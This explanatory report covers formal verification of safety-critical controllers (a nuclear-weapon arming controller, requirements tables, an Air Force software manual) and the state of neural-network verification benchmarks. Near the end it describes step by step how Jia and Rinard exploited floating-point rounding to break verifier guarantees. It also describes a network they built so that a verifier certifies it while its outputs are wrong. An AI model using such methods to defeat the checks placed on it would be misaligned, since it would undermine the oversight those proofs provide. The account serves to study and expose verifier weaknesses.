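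Mayo and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey as evidence that starting from a formal model reduces faults even if nobody verifies anything afterward. They contrast this with LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Researchers had formally analyzed some of it after it was built, and random testing suggested that it was no more robust than other compilers. Mayo and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the design, not the analysis. Another explanation is that the analysis covered too little of LLVM to make a difference.

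They also selected random 20-node networks of logic gates that correctly added two one-bit numbers, then introduced errors in 1% of the bits during the calculation. Of the two networks Armstrong and colleagues show, the one averaging 1.5 inputs per node got an average of 0.10 output bits wrong, and the one averaging 2.5 inputs got 0.73 wrong. Mayo and colleagues then used NuSMV to examine every possible single-bit error in both networks. An error at any of the 20 time steps could corrupt the dense network's result, while the sparse network recovered from any error before the last five steps.

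The experiment shows that sparse connections can stop errors from spreading. Its connection to formal methods is only an analogy, because the networks differed in how densely they were connected, not in whether they were designed for proof. NuSMV could check both networks, so verifiability did not distinguish the sturdy one from the fragile one. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette describe the claim in their paper's abstract as "necessarily a qualitative one". A better test would have separate teams build the same controller with and without the constraints, then expose both versions to faults that the proofs do not cover.

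Engineers do not need the hypothesis for faults they can foresee, because they can add those faults to the model. Armstrong and colleagues let a damaged gate or sensor give any output and check whether the safety property still holds. The arming controller would fail such a check if radiation can flip any one stored bit, because a flip could turn the arming output from 0 to 1 with no code entered. The designers could store the output in two bits that must agree and run the search again, this time with the monitor that keeps its own record of the inputs. If they had stored "no symbols yet" as 00 and "full code" as 10, the search would find that one flipped bit followed by ENV and ARM still arms the weapon.

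## Written requirements: what makes a specification complete

A search can find a flipped bit only if the model includes bit flips. Deciding which faults a controller must survive is part of writing its requirements, and serious errors often begin in the requirements. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, cite a 1992 study that traced the safety-related software errors in NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft mainly to mistakes in functional and interface requirements.

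### Three meanings of "complete"

Engineers use "complete" in three senses. A proof is complete if it covers every reachable state for one stated property. A list of properties is complete if it includes one for each known hazard. A specification is complete if it defines the permitted response to every input in every reachable state.

Once "never arm unless authorized" is restated in terms of signals, only the proof remains. That proof guarantees little, because a dead controller with a single state and an output that stays off for every input would also pass. The search would check its five state-input pairs and confirm the requirement, even though the controller could not arm the weapon when authorized.

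A longer list of hazards may not help. Suppose the list has four: arming without the code, arming without the right flight, staying armed after a reset, and arming after a wrong guess. The dead controller avoids all four because it never arms. It fails only if the list also includes denying authorized use.

A complete specification does exclude the dead controller. For the arming output, it could read:

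> A wrong symbol that arrives before the code is complete permanently blocks arming. Otherwise, ARM turns the output on if the full code and ENV have both arrived since the last RESET. RESET turns the output off. No other input changes the output.

This specification determines the output after every possible sequence of inputs, so the dead controller violates it after A, B, ENV, ARM. Any two controllers that satisfy it produce the same output for the same inputs, even if they work differently inside.

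Sometimes several responses would be equally good, and Heitmeyer and colleagues warn that requiring one of them can overspecify a system. A specification can instead state which responses are acceptable, and it is still complete if it does so for every case.

### Requirements tables

Reviewers easily overlook a missing case in prose requirements because nothing on the page draws attention to it. A table has a place for each case. The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method goes back to a 1979 requirements document for the flight program of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. The software engineer David Parnas and others later extended the method and gave it a firmer mathematical basis.

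Heitmeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified reactor system that adds coolant when the water pressure is too low, unless an operator has overridden it. One table defines when coolant flows:

| Water pressure | Coolant off | Coolant on |
|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | always | never |
| Too low | if overridden | if not overridden |

If the conditions in a row are *c*₁ to *cₙ*, the row has to pass two tests:

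- **Coverage:** at least one condition is true in every case, so *c*₁ or *c*₂ or … or *cₙ* is always true.
- **Non-overlap:** no two conditions are ever true together, so *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* is always false when *i* and *j* differ.

If both cells of the second row contained "if overridden", the table would fail both tests. It would not define what happens without an override, and it would require the coolant to be both on and off when there is one. A program can find such errors one row at a time. It avoids state explosion because it doesn't have to search the system's states.

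A table can pass both tests and still be wrong. If the author swapped the two conditions in the second row, the table would still pass, but coolant would flow at low pressure only when the operator had blocked it.

Heitmeyer and colleagues ran their checker on a revised version of the A-7 requirements that two teams had already reviewed carefully. In 36 tables of this kind, with 98 rows in total, it reported 19 errors. Seventeen were real, and all of those were missing cases. Nine of them concerned a variable called Slewing, which could take three values although the tables covered only two. The reviewers probably missed these because the tables don't list a variable's possible values, so a reader checking for gaps has to look up the values elsewhere in the document, which sometimes omitted them.

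The checker also examined three larger tables, with 700 rows, that define when the flight program changes from one mode to another. It found 57 overlaps, including one in which a single event could take the program from its inertial navigation mode into either of two other modes. A few of the 57 were probably false alarms, since some of the events may be impossible in practice. Checking all the tables took about four minutes.

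At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, reviewers did this work by hand, as part of a certification that cost more than $40 million and involved 40 kilograms of documents. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, Parnas observed that the reviewers spent too much time on these simple checks, which distracted them from harder safety questions.

### Unlisted events and the TCAS II requirements

SCR applies the coverage test only to tables of conditions. Tables of events list just the events that change something, and an unlisted event changes nothing by default. This keeps the tables short and makes the specification formally complete, but a reader cannot tell from the table whether the author forgot an unlisted event or left it out deliberately.

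Heimdahl and Leveson were stricter in their work on TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Its requirements were written in RSML, a language that combines diagrams of states with tables of the conditions for each transition. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a specification is complete in RSML only if it explicitly states every possible input event and the system's response. It must also be consistent, so that no event can lead to two different states. A prototype tool checked large portions of the TCAS II requirements and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

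*On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later report on this line of work, informally describes the analysis as determining whether large logical expressions are always true. To avoid false alarms, a program must account for how the conditions relate to each other. In the reactor example, one event is the pressure rising to an upper limit and another is the pressure falling below a lower limit. A program that treats these as unrelated yes-or-no statements will report that both could happen at once. To rule this out, the program needs information about which limit is higher and must be able to reason about numbers. No program can do this analysis for every such expression, so the tool sometimes needs help from its user.

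Unreachable states also cause false alarms. The arming controller's table has 80 entries, but only 45 concern reachable states. A specification can leave the other 35 blank and still be complete, but a checker that looks at one row at a time will flag those blanks as omissions because it cannot determine which states are reachable.

### Gap-free verification

Hardware engineers have the same difficulty with lists of properties. After deriving properties from the requirements and proving each one, they have to decide whether they have proved enough. Punnoose (2020), in *Ensuring completeness of formal verification with Gap Free Verification*, describes how Sandia used a commercial tool from OneSpin to decide this. He points out that requirements usually describe what a device should do, because that suits testing, and that "shall not" requirements sometimes get left out.

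The tool requires every property to have the form "if this happens, then the outputs are these", with a marked start and end. It then works as follows:

1. One property fixes the outputs and the externally visible state after a reset.
2. From that point, the tool checks that the conditions of the remaining properties cover every possible sequence of inputs.
3. At the end of each property, another takes over. The tool checks again that the possible successors leave out no input.
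4. For every property, the tool checks that the outputs have only one possible value.

By induction, the properties then cover runs of any length. The tool compares the properties only with each other, so engineers have to prove separately that the design satisfies them. If "Never arm unless authorized" were the only property, it would fail the fourth check, because it allows the output to be either on or off once the code and the flight signal have arrived.

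At Sandia, the method showed that two components for on-chip communication had outputs that no property checked. It also showed that the existing properties ignored inputs in which two unusual operations arrive back to back. In an arithmetic unit, the team found that changing the inputs during a calculation altered the result. The designers replied that they had never intended anyone to use the unit that way. Whether this was a bug depends on whether the inputs were assumed to stay fixed during a calculation, which the specification should have stated.

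Some of these components had no full written requirements, so the team worked backwards from the properties to a specification. Such a specification can be useful documentation, but it describes what the design does, so it may include the design's mistakes. The tool also cannot handle a requirement that something eventually happens, so engineers have to replace it with a time limit and an assumption that the awaited event occurs in time. Punnoose gave his talk at a meeting organized by the tool's vendor and did not report how many gaps were found or how many hours the work took, so it is hard to judge how much work the method takes or how often it finds something serious.

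### A symbol after the code

The arming controller's rules cover every case, but an English description of them might not. Suppose the description were: "The code is A then B. A wrong symbol locks the controller. Once the code and the flight signal have arrived, ARM turns the output on. RESET starts over." If someone enters A and B and then presses A again, it is unclear whether the controller should lock because the extra symbol is wrong or ignore it because the code is already complete.

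In three of the nine reachable states, the full code has already arrived, and the description doesn't say what happens if another A or B follows. This leaves six of the 45 state-input pairs unspecified. A gap-free check would report the omission, because after A and B some property covers ENV, ARM and RESET, but none covers another A or B. The rule "otherwise nothing changes", which the controller's table uses, would hide the gap by setting an outcome for these pairs without anyone having considered them.

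The designers have at least three reasonable choices. They can ignore the extra symbol, lock the controller and turn the output off, or turn the output off and treat the symbol as the start of a new attempt. All three pass the check that uses the monitor, so the "never" requirement gives no reason to prefer one, but they differ greatly in use. If the controller ignores the symbol, an officer whose finger slips still has a working weapon. If it locks, the same slip permanently disables the weapon, and anyone who reached the keypad after the code was entered could do the same. But locking would also stop a faulty keypad that was sending a stream of symbols.

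A programmer who had to guess might also choose something worse, such as having the extra symbol lock the controller but leave the output unchanged. After A, B, ENV, ARM and A, the controller would then be both armed and locked. Because a locked controller ignores RESET, the output would stay on forever. The search with the monitor would find this in six inputs, ending with the ignored RESET.

### Generating a controller from its requirements

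If a program writes the controller, it also determines whatever the specification leaves open. In a method Smith developed at Sandia, the designer supplies a rough model and a set of safety requirements. A program turns these into constraints and applies them repeatedly until nothing changes. The solution consists of an inductive invariant and a condition, called a guard, for each transition. The designer doesn't need to verify the required properties afterwards, because the program has already built them into the controller.

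For the arming controller, a method of this kind could start from a sketch in which ARM always turns the output on. The requirement is that if *a* = 1, then *p* = 2 and *e* = 1. ARM leads to a permitted state only if *p* = 2 and *e* = 1 already, so the method makes that condition the guard on ARM. The result is the controller that the engineers would have drawn by hand.

The method can go wrong if the sketch contains the faulty reset, which clears the code and the latch but leaves the output on. If the program can only add guards, it will make the controller ignore RESET whenever the output is on, which satisfies the requirement but leaves nobody able to disarm the weapon. If the requirement uses the monitor instead, ignoring RESET no longer helps, because the monitor clears its record anyway. The only guard that prevents a violation is then one that never lets ARM take effect, so the program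 would produce the dead controller and a proof that it is correct.

Adding the "always" half prevents this. If the specification also requires the output to be on immediately after ARM whenever the conditions are met, no set of guards satisfies it, and the program has to report that the sketch is unusable. Smith's method accepts only safety requirements, but this one qualifies because it has a deadline of one step. He tested a prototype on examples, some of which reflected actual problems faced by designers.

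### From authorization to an observable event

All of these methods need requirements stated in terms of signals, while the rule for nuclear weapons is about a decision by the President. Parnas and Jan Madey's Four-Variable Model, which Heitmeyer and colleagues use as the framework for SCR, separates the software's signals from the world outside it. *Monitored* quantities are facts about the world, such as the water pressure in a reactor, and *inputs* are what the sensors deliver to the software. *Outputs* are what the software sends, and *controlled* quantities are what changes in the world as a result. Engineers can state a requirement as a relation between monitored and controlled quantities, but the software can only relate inputs to outputs, so the system meets the requirement only if the devices connecting the software to the world also work correctly.

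Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on requirements in the 1990s, put a similar idea as a logical formula:

> K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement about the world, S is the specification of the machine, and K is what we assume about the world outside it. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S together. For the "never" half of the rule:

- R: the weapon never arms unless the President has authorized its use.
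- S: the arming output is never on unless the correct code has arrived since the last reset.
- K: the correct code arrives only if the President has authorized its use.

The search proves that the controller satisfies S. People and procedures outside the logic have to make K true, and if K is false, R no longer follows. The "always" half needs the opposite assumption, that the code arrives in time whenever the President authorizes use. Precautions that support one assumption can weaken the other, since restricting access to the code makes it harder to steal but also harder to deliver.

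Use control can be specified because the government created a signal to stand for the decision. It chose a code that is exact, unlikely to occur by chance, and under its control. People judge whether an order is genuine before anything reaches the logic. In perception tasks, the machine itself has to judge, so no one can replace that judgment with a code.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A program can check that a table covers every value of a variable because the specification lists the values. There is no such list of everything that might happen to a weapon, so no method can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

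Checklists based on experience help engineers find gaps in a specification. Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes 26 criteria from the mid-1980s for finding missing, incorrect or ambiguous requirements. Trials on American and Japanese spacecraft supported their usefulness, and engineers have used them as a checklist on real systems. The list has since grown to more than 60 criteria, which makes it more useful but also means that an engineer who had met all 26 original criteria could still have missed something. The Department of Energy's surety program aims to address vulnerabilities in every phase of a weapon's life, which suggests that designers cannot find them all at the start.

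### What the Air Force requires in writing

The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020) shows how official rules apply these ideas. It covers the weapon systems around the warhead, such as aircraft and missiles, as well as programmable chips. Its central concept is the *critical signal*, an action or message that deliberately helps to ready a weapon for use or to make it safe again. One such signal, "Authorize", is the entry of the permissive action link code or a similar mechanism. "Arm" means readying the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. The manual even defines "human intent" as an action by an authorized person, which a machine can observe.

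The office responsible for a weapon system has to write an analysis that follows each critical signal from human intent to the function it activates. The analysis must include every component in between, the effect each could have on the signal, and the mechanisms that protect the signal. Developers also have to identify the faults that could affect critical signals, and a separate verification organization checks that list for completeness. Developers need a process that makes the safety requirements "complete, consistent, correct, verifiable, and traceable", but the manual gives no formal test of completeness like the ones for SCR tables. Verifiers can trace every requirement assigned to the software to a verification goal, which shows that they have omitted none of the requirements they were given.

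The manual also distinguishes between a safe controller and a working one. Software may send a critical signal "only if" it recognizes all the applicable preconditions. The dead controller obeys this rule but fails the accompanying verification guidance, which uses "if and only if". Elsewhere, the Department of the Air Force explains that failing to pass on a critical signal is generally a matter of reliability, while failing to cancel one is a matter of safety. A single human action must be enough to withdraw intent, and the software must then cancel the signal within a time limit.

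Some rules cover faults that a simple model would leave out. The bit patterns that represent states must differ in enough bits that flipping two cannot turn one valid value into another. Storing "no symbols yet" as 00 and "full code" as 10 would be unacceptable. For the most critical software, the verification organization must write its own requirements for detecting sabotage and unintended actions, and it must not share its methods with the developers. The verifiers may use testing, demonstration, inspection or analysis, so the manual does not require an exhaustive proof.

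The manual does not mention machine learning, but several of its rules would make it hard to put a neural network in the path of a critical signal. Its definition of software includes external parameters and data files, which would seem to cover a network's learned numbers. Verifiers are supposed to confirm that all source code, including generated code, is intelligible and easy to audit. Developers have to trace safety requirements down to the smallest unit of software, typically a single function, but nobody can ordinarily say which requirement a particular number in a trained network serves.

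The Air Force last amended this edition in August 2022 and has been working on a replacement. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists met for three days to rewrite it, partly to keep up with emerging technology. According to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the meeting took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year. The new edition could address machine learning by name.

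## Benchmarks: what can be proved about neural networks

Verifiers would want to know what they could prove about a neural network before letting it handle a critical signal. They can now prove a good deal in seconds about a network with five inputs and a few hundred nodes, but very little about one the size of a modern chatbot.

### Networks made of flat pieces

A simple neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In most of the networks below, this function is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If V holds the values in a layer, W the weights and B the constants, then for layer *i*:

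> Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

Training sets the weights and constants, which together are the network's parameters.

Apart from the ReLUs, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. A ReLU is *active* when it receives a positive number, which it passes on, and *inactive* when it receives a negative number, which it replaces with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore *piecewise linear*, meaning that it divides its inputs into regions with flat boundaries and applies one linear formula in each. Within a region, a standard solver can quickly check a requirement such as "the output is never above 1.5". The infinitely many real inputs thus fall into finitely many regions, much like the clock readings of a timed automaton.

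A neural network running on a computer has a finite number of possible inputs, although people often say that networks are hard to verify because their inputs are continuous. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or roughly 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰, possible images. Nobody could list them all. The possible strings of a 64-symbol arming code are also too numerous to list, but the controller that reads the code has only 133 reachable states. An image classifier has no such small set of states. Two different images usually produce different numbers in every layer, and nobody has a short description of which images the network treats alike.

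### Bounds and splits

A network with two inputs shows what a verifier has to do. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be:

> f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives at most 1 and the sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. One difference is the negative of the other, so the two ReLUs can never both give 1, but the intervals do not record that connection.

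Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ restores the connection. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first gives x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first gives 0 and the second gives x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the requirement holds.

Each ReLU that could be active or inactive may require a split, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. The maximum is lower for a network with few inputs. Fifty flat boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces. If a network with five inputs has six layers of 50 ReLUs, and each layer cuts every existing piece again, the total is at most about 2 × 10³⁸, which is still far too many to list. For a network that takes in thousands of pixel values, this limit reduces the number of cases very little.

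### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialized tools could handle only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could handle, and proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. "NP" means that a yes answer can be supported by evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. "Complete" means, as in "PSPACE-complete", that every problem in NP can be rewritten as a question about a network.

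Turning a logic formula into a network shows why. Each yes-or-no variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes ReLU(z − x − y), which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so it detects values in between. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these expressions zero. A method that could quickly check every network would therefore also solve every such formula quickly.

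This worst case is, if anything, milder than the one for circuits with memory, where the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete. The reason engineers can verify controllers but struggle with image classifiers must therefore lie in the structure of the systems they work with in practice, not in worst-case complexity.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Simplex starts with trial values and repairs the ones that violate a limit. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs these violations, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs don't resolve the violation. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs.

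Katz and colleagues tried the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs describing the aircraft and an approaching intruder. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn. Among other things, they proved that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Each requirement covers a range of distances, angles and speeds.

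Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition uses ten properties of these networks, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In 2026 each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools completed all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Checks that once ran for days now finish within two minutes, though some of the speed comes from better hardware, since PyRAT could use a graphics processor.

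These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. Proving that two aircraft following the advice will stay apart would also require a model of how the aircraft move. Another benchmark, cersyve, includes motion by combining in each network a controller, the system it controls and a learned safety certificate, which marks some of the system's states as safe. The verifier has to show that the certificate respects the safety limits and that no step leads out of the safe set. This is the same induction that proved the arming controller correct, applied to every state in a continuous range. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding violations in six. The networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, but within those limits researchers can verify a neural controller over its entire range.

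### Lines instead of intervals

The most successful tools today use *linear bound propagation*. They bound each ReLU with one straight line below it and another above it, instead of a lowest and a highest number. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. In the two-input example, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are (z + 1)/2 and (−z + 1)/2, with z = x₁ − x₂. These add up to 1, so the tools can prove the requirement without the split that intervals needed.

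Lines are not always enough. Katz and colleagues describe a tiny network with one input, two ReLUs and one output, whose output always equals its input. One network of this kind computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and a verifier has to show that the output never exceeds the input by more than 0.1. The upper line for the first ReLU is (x + 1)/2. For the second it needs a lower line, and −αx works for any α from 0 to 1. The resulting bound on the difference between output and input is:

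> ½ + (α − ½)x

With α at 0 or 1, this can be as high as 1. The best choice, α = ½, lowers it to ½, which is still above 0.1. If we split on the sign of x, both ReLUs are known exactly, so the difference is 0.

The program alpha-beta-CROWN, which has won the competition's latest round, combines adjustable lines with splits in a method called *branch and bound*. Leaving out its refinements, the method works as follows:

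1. Bound the number that each ReLU receives, over the whole range of inputs. Some ReLUs turn out to be always active or always inactive and need no split.
2. Bound the output with lines, adjusting their slopes to make the bound as tight as possible. If the bound meets the requirement, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise choose a ReLU that could still be either active or inactive, and split the problem into two branches.
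4. Repeat step 2 for each branch, and drop the branches that meet the requirement.

In the worst case, this continues until every ReLU in a branch is fixed. Meanwhile, the tools search for an input that violates the requirement, and finding one would end the work immediately.

The "beta" in the name refers to how the method handles splits. When a split concerns a ReLU deep inside the network, its condition is a complicated constraint on the inputs, and earlier methods used a slow linear-programming solver to handle it. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds the condition to the bound itself. Suppose z is at least 0 on one branch, and the upper line for the output is 1 − z. If z could be anything from −1 to 1, the bound would be 2. But on this branch βz is never negative when β is 0 or more, so 1 − z + βz is also a valid upper bound, and β = 1 lowers it to 1. Because every such β gives a valid bound, the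 program can adjust β by trial, just as it adjusts the slopes, and graphics processors do this quickly.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the competition, shows how much the splits contribute. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, and it proved 54 of the 139 true collision-avoidance properties.

### Results from 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight participating teams. In 2026 there were eleven, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of these, or 94%, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A selection of its results shows how much the benchmarks differ:

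| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
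| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The sentence filters, with about 4,000 parameters, supply almost a third of the properties. The alpha-beta-CROWN team itself proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, and had removed cases that simple bounds could prove. The percentages therefore measure progress on selected problems, not the share of images on which a network is reliable.

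For images, the usual requirement is *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer must not change for any input within a set distance of a given one. The vision transformer benchmark uses small images of 3,072 values, each of which may rise or fall by up to 1/255, or one step of brightness. One proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, digital images, far more than any test could. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, so even a million proofs would leave almost all of them unexamined. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but the photographs a camera might take also lie far outside the regions around a few test images.

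A network's size, like the number of states in a controller, is by itself a poor guide to how hard verification will be. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the main track, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only one pixel change. In that case most ReLUs probably stay active or stay inactive across all the allowed inputs, so the verifier has few cases to split, however many parameters the network has. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet the same tool left 77 of their 200 properties undecided.

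### When the verifiers disagree

Nobody knows the right answer to most of the competition's questions in advance. If one tool reports that a property holds and another that it fails, the second must supply a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and alpha-beta-CROWN one.

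A claim that a property holds is much harder to check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. ACT may have been right, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases in which a search found a counterexample. But it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its 77 additional claims deserve some doubt.

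The rules even allow credit for answers that are not proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's range from samples, and its developer calls its claims that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of these claims. In the main track of the hardware competition, by contrast, a model checker must supply an invariant that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

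Some benchmarks have known answers. One of them, SAT ReLU, contains 100 networks that encode logic formulas, half with solutions and half without. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers had Claude, a language model, write most of the program over two months. Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, but a wrong claim that a property holds would have gone unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

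### Training networks that are easier to verify

*Certified training*, unlike ordinary training, favors networks with short proofs. The training program computes bounds on the network's outputs as it learns and penalizes loose bounds. This makes the later proof easier but usually makes the network less accurate.

One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classifies 57.2% correctly, and the answer is provably correct for 35.5%. A person would hardly notice most of these changes. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of the same images correctly.

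Even for these networks, alpha-beta-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for one network. This is still better than in 2020, when the CIFAR-10 network in Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's experiments was provably robust for 44.7% of images at 2/255. Much of the progress has therefore come from changing the networks as well as the verifiers, which fits Mayo's advice to design systems for analysis from the start.

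### Transformers and language models

The *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, poses a difficulty that simple ReLU networks don't, because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Bounds on such products are often loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − x, and interval bounds put their product between 0 and 1, though its true maximum is ¼. A transformer has many such products in every layer, and the looseness can build up.

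The competition's two vision transformers are therefore unusually small. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The sentence filters recognize certain kinds of question, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, over a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of the same sentence. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 such properties, and 662 of them did not hold. A proof covers every point in the box, but it cannot show that the next rewording will fall inside, because that depends on the large model.

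*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the outputs of two complete language models, BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. The method tests whether the output stays the same when the vectors representing a text change slightly. It estimates the effect from the network's slopes at the original vectors, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor because the slopes change nearby. With a factor of 2.0, random sampling and a directed search found no wrong result in 450 cases. For changes within a radius of 0.002, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the share of successful certificates from 54% to 40%.

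A safety factor checked by sampling is good evidence but not a strict proof, because the search could have missed a counterexample. The regions are also so small that each probably contains no text except the original, since the vectors for different words usually lie much farther apart than 0.002. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 word pieces, which gives about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible texts of 1,000 pieces. The check also covers only a single next piece, while a chatbot adds each piece to its text and runs again, so an error can affect everything that follows.

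The largest model in this line of work is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts replacements for parts of the model, called blocks, and measures how closely each one matches the original. A machine-checked theorem then combines the errors of the blocks into a bound for the whole model. However, a later block can magnify an earlier error. If every block could double the error it receives, an error in the first could grow about a millionfold over the next 20. *BlockCert* assumes a limit on this growth, measures the errors on sampled text, and explicitly makes no claim about all possible inputs to a real language model.

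Deployed language models are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Some openly published models now have about a trillion parameters. Spreading verification over more processors may help, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) does this with two techniques that developers use to train very large models. This addresses the shortage of memory, but adding processors does not by itself tighten the bounds or reduce the number of splits.

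### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers model a network as calculating with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each step and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In ordinary single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because near 100 million the format can represent only every eighth whole number. Subtracting first gives 1.

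Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find errors that a proof had supposedly ruled out. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to give an exact answer for every property, in the following way:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just reported the network as robust around it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of that image with the smallest margin between the right class and another.
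3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to parts of this variation, and kept the changes that reduced the margin, until the running network gave a different answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network's calculations, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. A fast method for graphics processors that rounds less accurately accounted for 32 of the 82. Each method had its own failures, so a proof that holds on one computer can fail on another.

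An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to lie this close to the boundary, so the danger comes mainly from somebody who searches for a failure. Use control must assume such a person exists. The danger is greater if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose decision depended entirely on rounding errors, and a verifier based on linear bounds declared it robust. They found misclassified inputs for all five methods of calculation. They also showed how further layers could magnify the errors to make the network's outputs look normal.

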